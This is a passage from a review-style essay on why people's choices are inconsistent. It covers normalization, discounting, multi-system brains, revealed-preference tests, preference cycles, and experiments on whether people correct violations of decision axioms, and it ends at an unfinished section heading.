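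They suggest that a valuable third option holds people's attention. Their participants took longer to choose when the third snack was valuable, and looked at it for longer. Summerfield and Dumbalska, in *How does value distract?*, call the failed replication convincing but point out that it does not refute the monkey results. Attention would not explain those results, because the monkeys chose about ten times faster than the people and showed a larger effect.

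Other studies of people have mixed results. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports, from data collected at three sites, that a third option can either improve or harm the choice between the other two. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* finds that divisive normalisation is a poor description of how people value options they have learned about from rewards. The most direct evidence for divisive normalisation comes from *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, in which stimulating part of the parietal cortex disrupted the third option's harmful effect. Relative coding exists in monkey neurons, but it is unclear how much human inconsistency it explains.

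A different form of relative coding could produce a preference cycle without any noise. Landry and Webb (2017), in *Pairwise Normalization*, propose that people compare options two at a time, one attribute at a time, and normalise each comparison. Suppose the shopper choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments rates the balls like this:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
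| Box 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Box 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A simple version of the model divides a box's rating for each colour by the two boxes' combined rating for that colour, then adds up the results to give the box's score. When she compares boxes 1 and 2, box 1 scores 4/6 + 2/8 + 6/10 = 1.52, and box 2 scores 2/6 + 6/8 + 4/10 = 1.48. Box 2 beats box 3 and box 3 beats box 1 by the same margin. If she had added up the ratings instead, each box would have scored 12 and she would have been indifferent.

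### Several systems in one brain

The hyperbolic curve may come from two systems. Foxall describes a model in which brain regions involved in emotion discount the future steeply and more "cognitive" regions discount it gently, each at a constant rate. Suppose one system halves a reward's value for each day of delay, the other takes off 1% a day, and the person acts on the average of the two values. On the day the $60 is due, she values it at $60 and the $100 at $49. Twenty days earlier, she values them at $25 and $39. Her preference therefore switches from the $100 to the $60 as the date approaches, even though the first system always gives the $60 the higher value and the second always gives it to the $100.

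Foxall cites a brain-scanning experiment that fits this model. Regions such as the ventral striatum became active when people considered immediate rewards, and parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex became active when they considered later ones. This does not show that each region has its own preferences. It also does not support the picture of a rational layer on top of an ancient emotional one, which Georgia Tech's *The Myth of the ‘Lizard Brain’* rejects.

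Natural selection could favour a brain whose parts work against each other. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents, meaning parts that act as if they had different goals.

An invented example shows how a brain's limited capacity could make its choices conflict. An animal has to respond to hunger, thirst and danger, each of which has ten levels. With a separate response for each of the 1,000 combinations, it could always do the best thing. If its brain has room for only a few dozen responses, it might do better with three parts, each with ten responses to one need, and a rule that the animal follows whichever part responds most strongly. The animal's only purpose is to survive,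 but one part pushes it towards water while another pushes it away from the predators there. It will sometimes make the wrong choice because no part takes account of the whole situation.

Livnat and Pippenger (2008) later showed in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* that for almost all tasks, the best decision-makers of limited complexity make repeatable, predictable mistakes. A rough count suggests why. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 possible situations, and there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, ways to assign a yes-or-no response to each situation. Each of these assignments is a different task. But 50 simple components with two inputs each can be wired together in fewer than 10^240 ways, so networks of this size can perform only a tiny fraction of the tasks without mistakes. However, "almost all tasks" means almost all mathematically possible tasks,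 and the ones animals face may have simpler patterns that a small network can handle.

A brain with conflicting parts can still make consistent choices, for example by adding up fixed scores that each part gives to the options. But the online essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* points out that many other ways of combining several agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ranking.

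Separate systems may have other advantages. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, compare a fully connected brain, in which every module is linked to every other, with a modular one, in which two modules work independently and a third picks the output closer to its own standard. Every harmful mutation affects behaviour in the fully connected brain, but a mutation in one of the modular brain's two independent modules may do no harm, because the third can use the other's output. In their model, lineages with modular brains therefore grow faster in a stable environment. When conditions change in ways that animals can't detect, disagreement between modules also helps by making individuals behave differently from each other, so that some are likely to suit the new conditions.

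Competition between individuals can also preserve an impulsive system. Tomlin and colleagues simulated a population in which each agent had some probability of overriding its automatic response. Agents acting automatically ate all the food they found, while agents acting with control stored some for later. But when an automatic agent and a controlled one reached the same food together, the automatic one got it because it didn't spend time deliberating. Control could spread at first and then lose its advantage as it became common. After that, it either rose and fell repeatedly or died out.

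Both models build in the advantage that produces their result (independent advice or speed), so they show how a divided brain could evolve, not how the human brain did. Simulations in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* also suggest that division can be useful, though they don't model evolution. Artificial agents had to keep several bodily variables in balance, and those with a separate subagent for each need did better than undivided ones.

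### What it would take to remove the conflicts

Less noise would reduce the mistakes that a third option causes. If the noise in the example with A, B and C fell by half, B would come out ahead of A 13% of the time instead of 29%. Noise can change within one animal, as it seems to have done in the marmosets Yamada tested hungry and full. But less noise would make the ornament shopper's cycle more regular, because the cycle comes from the way she compares the boxes. To break the cycle, she would have to value each box as a whole.

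A hyperbolic discounter would need a differently shaped curve to stop reversing over time, because becoming more patient would not be enough. If the woman's k fell from 0.2 to 0.02, she would always choose the $100 when it came five days after the $60, but she would still reverse if it came fifty days after. Discounting at a constant rate would prevent all such reversals, although it would not necessarily make her patient. Someone who discounts at 0.12 per day consistently prefers the $60 when the $100 comes five days later. Bundling or a commitment device could help the woman keep to her plan without changing the curve.

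If separate systems cause the conflict, making a person's choices consistent would require changing the systems or how they combine. Giving one system full control would make the two-system discounter consistent, but she would lose whatever the other contributes. A single system that took everything into account would avoid this loss. But on Livnat and Pippenger's analysis, to perform as well as the conflicting systems, it might need more computing power than the brain has.

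## Measuring how inconsistent people are

These mechanisms could make people's choices conflict constantly or only now and then. To find out how often choices conflict, economists give people many choices at different prices and check whether one ranking of the options could fit them all. Psychologists have mostly looked for preference cycles by asking people to choose between the same few gambles again and again.

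### The revealed-preference test

Suppose a woman buys one basket of fruit when she could have afforded another. Economists call the basket she bought "revealed preferred" to the other. If the other basket was also cheaper, she could have bought it and more fruit besides, so if she always prefers more fruit to less, she must strictly prefer the basket she chose. Her purchases contradict each other if these preferences form a cycle with at least one strict preference in it. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if there are no such cycles, some utility function that rises with the amount of each fruit fits every purchase.

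Two purchases are enough for a violation:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 (bought) |

In both weeks she spent 10 when the other basket would have cost 8, so each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other. No utility function can rank each of them above the other.

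Afriat also proposed a score for how serious such violations are, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and count a basket as revealed preferred only to those the person could have bought with the reduced budget. With e = 0.9, the woman has 9 to spend and the other basket costs 8, so the contradiction remains. It disappears once e falls to 0.8, when her budget no longer exceeds the cost of the other basket, so her score is 0.8.

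Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the score as a measure of overspending. Suppose a basket's utility is the lower of its costs at week 1 and week 2 prices. Both baskets then have a utility of 8, which she could have reached in either week by spending 8. She spent 10, so she wasted 20% of her budget.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the score can miss a contradiction if two baskets cost exactly the same. If apples and pears had both cost 1 in week 2, both baskets would have cost 6, and buying the one with 4 apples would still have contradicted her choice in week 1. But even the smallest cut in her budget would have made the other basket unaffordable, so her score would have been 1.

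The score also depends on a person's worst contradiction, so one careless choice can lower it a lot. In the 2017 thesis *Extent of Irrationality of the Consumer*, removing each person's most wasteful choice raised the share of people who wasted 5% or less of their budget from 45% to 64%. Some researchers therefore also report the Houtman-Maks index, the largest share of a person's choices that one ranking could fit. For the fruit buyer, that share is one choice out of two.

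### How people score

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that changed each time. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that each had an equal chance of being the one. The average consistency score was 0.881, so the typical participant wasted about 12% of the budget. Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than young people, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes. Among households with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth.

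People can score high without choosing sensibly. Someone who puts everything into the same account every time scores 1, even though she often pays more for the same chance of winning. The accounts were equally likely to pay out, so swapping them should have made no difference. When Choi and colleagues added to the data a copy of each choice with the accounts swapped, the average score fell to 0.733.

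Shoppers are, on average, about as consistent in a supermarket as in an experiment. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese chain a 22-choice version of the two-account test and also scored their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months (*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*). The average score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Only 1.5% of simulated people who chose at random scored above 0.9 in the experiment, and 6.2% did in the supermarket.

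But the customers who scored well in the experiment were no more likely than the others to score well in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They kept each person's prices and budgets but shuffled the way she had divided her money, then checked whether her real choices scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffled versions. In the experiment 77% of people passed, but in the supermarket only 23% did. A shopper who spends about the same share on meat every month will score well however the months are shuffled, so a high supermarket score may reflect habit more than careful attention to prices. Tastes can also change over two years. The shoppers seemed to want different food in spring than in autumn or winter, which lowers the score for the whole period even if they were consistent within each season.

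Few people are perfectly consistent on a harder test. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. Only 20 made choices that some utility function could fit exactly, and nobody's choices fitted expected utility exactly.

Some choices that departed from expected utility still fit a consistent ranking. One account had a known 1/3 chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Suppose a woman buys more of the known account than of the cheaper unknown one, although the known one costs more. If she maximises expected utility, she must think that the cheaper unknown account has less than a 1/3 chance. If she does the same after the unknown accounts swap prices, she must think that the other one has less than a 1/3 chance too. Both can't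 be true, because their chances add up to 2/3. But she may have a consistent ranking that reflects a dislike of unknown odds. When Dembo and colleagues required expected utility, 29% of people scored above 0.9. When they allowed rankings that treat unknown odds differently from known ones, 68% did.

*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the odds are known, most people's violations of independence are small next to their violations of more basic conditions. Those conditions are that a person has a complete and transitive ranking of the options and never takes a gamble that is worse whatever their attitude to risk. Giving up independence, as Allais wanted, would therefore do little to make these people's choices fit a theory.

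### The dispute over preference cycles

The best-known evidence that people have preference cycles comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. It used five gambles, given here with the prizes from a later version:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

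The chance of winning differs only slightly between neighbouring gambles, so a person may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference between a and e is too big to ignore, so she chooses e over a, which completes a cycle.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight whose early choices suggested such a cycle. They then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time, and concluded that five of the eight had intransitive preferences.

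Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if her preferences never do. They give the example of a professor who lets a student offer her two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking changes:

- Monday: A, B, C
- Wednesday: B, C, A
- Friday: C, A, B

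A person can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, even if her ranking on any given day is transitive.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's choices could come from some mixture of transitive rankings. Transitivity then limits how often she can make each choice:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For the professor, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time has a sum of 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce her choices, even though her majority choices are transitive.

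Only one of Tversky's eight students broke this limit by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students they had not selected in advance. Again only one student clearly broke the limit, in two of the three sets.

However, choices that are compatible with transitive preferences may fit a theory of cycles even better. Ranyard and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation using Tversky's data and four replications. Three of the replications had tested all their participants, not just those likely to show cycles. In these three, an explanation that breaks the limit on mixtures fit best for 20 of the 77 participants, although only one of the 20 came from Regenwetter's experiment.

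Ranyard and colleagues could also predict fairly well who would show majority cycles. Using separate sets of choices, they and the original experimenters identified 29 people as likely to show them. The evidence favoured majority cycles for 20 of these people, but for only 5 of 31 others. Random slips would not be so predictable, though a stable mixture of transitive rankings could be.

So perhaps a quarter of people have real preference cycles on these gambles. Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles, and some other attempts to reproduce his pattern failed, according to *Risky decision making*. Cycles are probably much rarer in everyday choices.

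### Is consistency a stable trait?

If some people are lastingly more consistent than others, they should get similar scores each time they take a test. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked this in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

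reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

By a common standard, reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and good above that. In one experiment, 148 people made 40 choices about sharing money with their best friend and later took the same test again. The reliability of the efficiency score was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen displayed the choices, and 0.51 for the 97 people who returned five months later. For the Dutch data, Nitsch and colleagues compared two halves of the test and got 0.50. Each half had only about 12 choices, so the full test is probably more reliable.

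A precise test can still have low reliability if the people taking it are alike. Suppose the test's error has a standard deviation of 0.03. If people's true scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, reliability is 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0009) = 0.8. If their true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.03, reliability falls to 0.5 with the same error. A bathroom scale that is good enough for comparing most adults may be useless for ranking jockeys, because their weights are so similar.

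Nitsch and colleagues think reliability was low mainly because people are so alike. Most participants were highly consistent, and measurement error seemed small on tests with at least 20 choices. The average score for everybody predicted a person's next score better than her own previous score did.

The averages for large groups are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between individuals. Low reliability also makes correlations look weaker. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will look like 0.3. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found no link between the experiment and the supermarket, but a strong link should still have been visible in a sample of over 1,000. Random error is also unlikely to have created the link between consistency and wealth in the Dutch data, since it usually weakens such links.

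### How much is error?

Most of the inconsistency in the budget experiments is probably error, although no study gives a single figure for how much inconsistency is error. People usually waste only a modest share of their budgets, and a single choice can account for much of a low score. Practice also improves consistency. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the average score rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

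These errors may not be simple slips, because scores did not improve when Nitsch and colleagues let people revise some of their choices. People may barely care which of two similar divisions of the money they get, in which case revising a choice replaces one rough guess with another.

Systematic inconsistency is clearest in choices that researchers designed to reveal it, such as Tversky's gambles. The Allais-type problems are another example, because the usual pattern often still appears under Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test.

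The budget experiments may also miss systematic conflicts between different values. Experiments with only two goods can miss a cycle among three options, as the worms' food test could. Most budget experiments ask people to trade money for money, or one food for another, so someone could score 1 on all of them and still be unable to rank a career against having children.

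## Whether people correct inconsistencies they are shown

Savage later changed the answers he had given Allais in Paris. In 1954 he wrote that he had "corrected an error", but Allais did not think the original answers were mistaken. Most experiments on inconsistent choices cannot settle this disagreement, because they record only what people chose, not what they thought of their choices afterwards.

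Other researchers have shown people their own violations and let them choose again. If someone changes their choice after seeing that it breaks an axiom they accept, the violation was a mistake by their own standards, and helping them avoid it would give them more of what they want. If they understand the conflict and keep their choice, they violated the axiom intentionally, and it may not bind them. But people may also keep their choice because they didn't follow the explanation, hardly care which option they get, or are tired of answering questions.

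### Arguing with people about the Allais choices

In 1974, Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic gave 29 people the Allais problem. Those who had violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's answers. When they all chose again, violations were still the most common pattern. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

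The economists Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with real money, in two experiments published in 2024. In the first, 41% of 147 students violated independence before reading the arguments. About half of these gave Allais's answers, and the rest made the opposite pair of choices, for which nobody has suggested a good reason. After reading the arguments, 41% again violated independence, but now 50 of the 61 violators gave Allais's answers. Sixteen students had switched from Allais's answers to obeying independence, while 31 had switched from obeying it to Allais's answers. Another 16 had switched from the opposite pair to obeying independence, and only two had done the reverse. So Savage's argument persuaded 32 students and Allais's persuaded 31, which left the total number of violations almost unchanged.

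Some students may have changed their choices just to comply with the argument they read. But in a separate experiment, Kruse found that people were about as likely to switch after reading both arguments as after reading only the one against their own choices.

### Choosing axioms, then breaking them

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which axioms they wanted to follow. They later showed participants their own answers, and did not argue with them at any point.

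In the first stage, participants saw 18 rules about gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. Suppose a participant accepts transitivity and the experimenters pick that decision for payment. If she then chooses gamble A over B and B over C, the rule gives her A over C. Six of the rules were axioms and six were their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". The other six were meaningless and were included to make the pattern less obvious.

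Three of the axioms were transitivity, independence and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The others were:

- **Dominance:** choose the gamble that gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- **Branch independence:** if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it in both with a different shared outcome should not change the choice. Allais's answers violate this.
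- **Repetition:** give the same answer whenever the same choice comes up. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this "consistency".

Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10% of the time. They accepted even the least popular axiom, branch independence, 82% of the time.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many of which had produced violations in earlier experiments. Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. They violated the axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and those they had rejected 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

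In the third stage, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen. They could change the gambles, give up the rule, do both or do nothing:

| | Violations of axioms (468) | Violations of opposite rules (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

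Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes. Some people will change their gambles to fit any rule they have accepted, even an absurd one, so the best evidence that people want to obey an axiom is the gap between the columns, not the 47% alone.

Tiredness may explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. In another version of the experiment, turning down a rule cost $1, so participants accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. Other participants may have liked the rule in general but wanted to make an exception.

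### Testing the result again

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled all the violations, so people who made more violations counted for more, as did axioms with more test questions (dominance had four, branch independence only one). Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of violations each person had corrected, and compared each axiom with its opposite. They found a clear gap only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

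In an earlier online follow-up by Nielsen and Rehbeck with 500 people, participants changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts with the independence axiom and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted and violated the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The gap was much smaller than in the Ohio laboratory, where the figures were 71% and 17%. Online participants may also have understood the rules less well: 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both.

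The lack of a clear gap for the other four axioms does not show that people violated them intentionally. In Ohio, participants corrected 79% of their violations of repetition, but so few had accepted its opposite that only seven conflicts were available for comparison.

### Corrections that wear off

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The students faced the same investments in several forms, such as a two-step gamble and a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers differed, the experimenters showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They also asked about pairs of answers that already matched. Students made conflicting answers consistent 46% of the time but changed matching ones only 2% of the time, so they weren't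 changing their answers just because someone had asked.

Of these students, 237 repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. Over the two sessions, their conflicts between different forms of a choice fell from 22% of those possible to 8%, and their preference cycles fell from 38% to 5%.

The fall in cycles is less impressive than it looks. Students shown a cycle could either rank the options from best to worst, which always gives a transitive order, or refuse to rank them. The correction also mostly wore off between sessions. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but was back to 0.8 at the start of the second.

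When students explained why they had changed an answer, 46% said they had made a mistake and 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the axioms, but a student who had no settled preference and formed one during the session could equally give the second reply. Students' final answers agreed across the two sessions 72% of the time, compared with 68% for their first answers. The increase should have been much larger if the procedure mainly uncovered preferences that students already had.

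### People who keep their violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio experiment had favoured the axioms. They ran their own version in Bonn without the opposite rules, and used gambles that give people a reason to violate the axioms. In this example, a single random draw decides what all three gambles pay:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
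|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose a woman hates finding out that the other gamble would have paid far more. When choosing between two gambles, she avoids the one that could leave her with the smaller fraction of what the other would have paid. Between X and Y, she picks Y, because X could leave her with €5 instead of €14. Between Y and Z, she picks Z, because Y could leave her with €3 instead of €9. But between X and Z, she picks X, because Z could leave her with €9 instead of €24. Her choices form a cycle, even though she has a reason for each one.

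In the last stage, participants reviewed all their choices for each axiom, whether or not they had violated it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up accepting the axiom, and intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up rejecting it. With 237 people and four axioms, there were 948 cases. Of these, 59% involved no violation and 16% were unclear. Of the remaining 25%, about 70% were intentional violations.

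They also classified the participants, but fewer than half fit clearly into a category. Of those who did, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake, and 52% (about 23% of all participants) rejected at least one axiom and made no mistakes.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which participants the experimenters counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted the axiom, which left out those most likely to violate it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the share of clear transitivity violations that were intentional fell from 73% to 43%, and the share for the other axioms also fell by about 30 percentage points.

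However, counting everyone introduces the opposite bias. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone may turn down a rule because she likes to make her own choices, not because she disagrees with it. Suppose she turns down transitivity for this reason, makes cyclic choices between gambles by mistake, and clicks through the last stage without changing anything. In Bonn, her violation would count as intentional, because it would count as a mistake only if she changed her gambles and also accepted the axiom. Inertia can explain at most 71% of the intentional violations, since people changed their minds about the axiom in the other 29%. The true intentional share for transitivity in Bonn is probably between 43% and 73%.

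The opposite rules may also have made people more likely to accept the axioms, because a sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one. In Bonn, where participants saw no opposite rules, they accepted the axioms only 61% of the time. But the Bonn experimenters also described the axioms in more detail and defined some of them differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opposite rules.

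The gambles differed as well. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of the three Ohio tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others. Anyone who produced a cycle there was probably not paying attention, and would readily correct it. The Bonn gambles made a cycle easier to defend. Similarly, there is no obvious reason to make the opposite choices to Allais's, and most of Humphrey and Kruse's students who had made them gave them up after reading Savage's argument.

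Regret cannot be the whole explanation. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same gambles in the Ohio format, which lists each gamble's prizes and chances without showing which prizes go together. They couldn't tell when one gamble would pay €5 and the other €14, so they had no reason to regret that difference. Yet 45% violated transitivity, compared with 28% in the main experiment, and 83% of the clear violations were intentional. Some participants may have had other reasons for their choices, and others may not have understood the problem.

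### The evidence for each axiom

In the table, the columns for the Ohio laboratory show the share of violations in which people changed their gambles to fit the rule. The columns for the Bonn laboratory show the share of clear violations that were intentional, first for all participants and then for those who had accepted the axiom at the start.

| | Ohio: axiom | Ohio: opposite rule | Bonn: everyone | Bonn: accepted axiom first |
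|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 14% | not tested | not tested |
| Transitivity | 66% | 0% | 73% | 43% |
| Dominance | 29% | 44% | 45% | 13% |
| Repetition | 79% | 43% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 25% | 91% | 63% |
| Independence | 34% | 24% | not tested | not tested |

When people correct violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, they usually treat them as mistakes. This is the only axiom for which a new experiment has confirmed the Ohio result, but the online participants did not correct most of their violations. All these tests used gambles, so they provide little evidence about cases like the polite guest's, where a third option changes what a choice means.

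Most people accept transitivity as a general rule. Benjamin and colleagues report that even the students who chose in cycles in Tversky's 1969 experiment often endorsed it when he pointed out the cycles. Cycles that come from inattention are mistakes. But a substantial minority of people, and perhaps a majority, seem willing to keep a cycle when they have a reason for each step, as in the Bonn gambles.

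**Dominance.** The case that nearly everyone wants to follow an axiom is strongest for dominance. People in Ohio corrected few of their violations, perhaps because they didn't see what was wrong with them. In Bonn, about half the participants violated dominance when the layout obscured which gamble was better, and nobody did when the Ohio format made it obvious. Those who had accepted the axiom at the start treated 87% of their clear violations as mistakes.

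**Repetition.** The Ohio participants corrected most of their violations, which suggests that the violations were slips. The Bonn study tested a different axiom, which requires people to treat two gambles alike if they offer the same prizes with the same chances, even if the prizes fall on different numbers in the draw. Someone who cares about regret has a reason to reject that axiom, but no reason to answer an identical question differently when it is repeated.

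The case that people violate an axiom intentionally is strongest for **branch independence**. Only 40% of the Bonn participants accepted this axiom, and even among those who did, most clear violations were intentional. This fits what Humphrey and Kruse found, since Allais's answers violate the same axiom. The Ohio participants corrected just over half of their violations, but they made only 22. In a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, participants rated the argument for Allais's answers as more convincing, but most then chose in line with expected utility.

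**Independence.** The evidence is mixed. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, participants also took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their gambles to fit independence about twice as often as they gave up independence (36% and 17%). Those who scored above average made each change about equally often (27% and 30%). If violating independence were simply a failure of reasoning, the better reasoners should have corrected it more often than the others did.

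On the other hand, Benjamin and colleagues split independence into six simpler conditions, and their students came to violate five of them much less often. The sixth requires a person to make the same choice whether or not she turned down a safe option to get there. Students violated it 14% of the time at both the beginning and the end. So people may accept most of what independence requires and still care about a safe option they gave up.

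Other ways of detecting mistakes don't settle whether these violations are mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to choices like the ones between $3,000 and $4,000, where people often violate independence. Checking whether people had misunderstood the problem gave no sign that the violations were mistakes. Asking how confident people were suggested that the choices without violations were the doubtful ones. Finally, the researchers looked for the same pattern in similar problems that involved no risk, where it would have to be an error. It appeared there too, but was much weaker once they excluded people who had wrongly thought those problems were risky.

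None of these experiments tested completeness directly, because participants normally had to choose an option. But the Cornell students could refuse to rank the options that formed a cycle. When they did, 46% said they didn't know which option they preferred, and only 15% said the options were equally good.

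## Procedures for repairing inconsistent preferences

To remove a cycle in her preferences, a person has to decide which preference to give up. The Cornell students decided by feel, and most of their cycles were back a few weeks later. Correcting conflicts one at a time may not help either. niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* quotes an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. She notices that she sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so she decides to like the two equally. Her preferences still form a cycle, because she prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples.

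A more systematic approach is to look for the consistent ranking that differs least from the preferences she already has.

### Counting changes

niplav (2022) represents each preference as an arrow from the preferred option to the other one. If there is no arrow between two options, the person has not ranked them, and arrows in both directions mean that she is indifferent. A ranking without ties has exactly one arrow between each pair, always pointing from the higher option to the lower. The distance between a person's preferences and a ranking is the number of arrows she would have to add or remove, so reversing an arrow counts as two changes.

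The ornament shopper has three arrows, from box 1 to box 2, from box 2 to box 3, and from box 3 to box 1. There are six ways to rank the boxes:

| Ranking | Preferences she keeps | Preferences she reverses | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 over 2, 2 over 3 | 3 over 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 over 3, 3 over 1 | 1 over 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 over 1, 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3, 3 over 1 | 4 |
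| 2, 1, 3 | 2 over 3 | 1 over 2, 3 over 1 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 over 1 | 1 over 2, 2 over 3 | 4 |

Three rankings are equally close to her preferences, and each puts a different box first. The procedure therefore rules out half of the rankings without determining which box she should buy.

Larger examples can have many more ties. In one of niplav's, a person has seven options, a to g, and seven preferences: a over b, b over c, c over d, c over e, e over f, f over g, and g over b. Five of these form a cycle through b, c, e, f and g. Of the 5,040 possible rankings, 49 are equally near. Each of them requires her to give up one preference in the cycle and add 15 new ones. The number of rankings depends on which preference she gives up:

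| Preference she gives up | Nearest rankings |
|---|---|
| b over c | 29 |
| e over f | 6 |
| f over g | 6 |
| c over e | 4 |
| g over b | 4 |

If she gives up her preference for g over b, then a, b, c, e, f and g must come in that order, and d can go in any of the four places after c. If she instead gives up her preference for b over c, then c, e, f, g and b must come in that order, but a can go anywhere before b and d anywhere after c. She has ranked only 7 of the 21 pairs, so most of the ties come from comparisons she has never made, not from the cycle.

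niplav also counted how often the nearest ranking is unique among all possible patterns of arrows. With two options there are four patterns. A single arrow in either direction settles the ranking, while no arrow or two arrows leave a tie, so the share is 50%. It falls to 28% for three options and 16% for four. The later paper gives 9.9% for five options and, from random samples, about 4% for seven. With seven options an average of 36 rankings tie, although that is still less than 1% of the 5,040.

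These figures exaggerate the problem for someone who has compared all her options. Among patterns with exactly one arrow between each pair, the nearest ranking is unique in 6 of 8 cases for three options and in 48 of 64 for four. Real people's preferences are also much more consistent than random patterns, at least in the budget experiments. But they do have gaps, as with the Cornell students who didn't know which option they preferred.

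### How hard the search is

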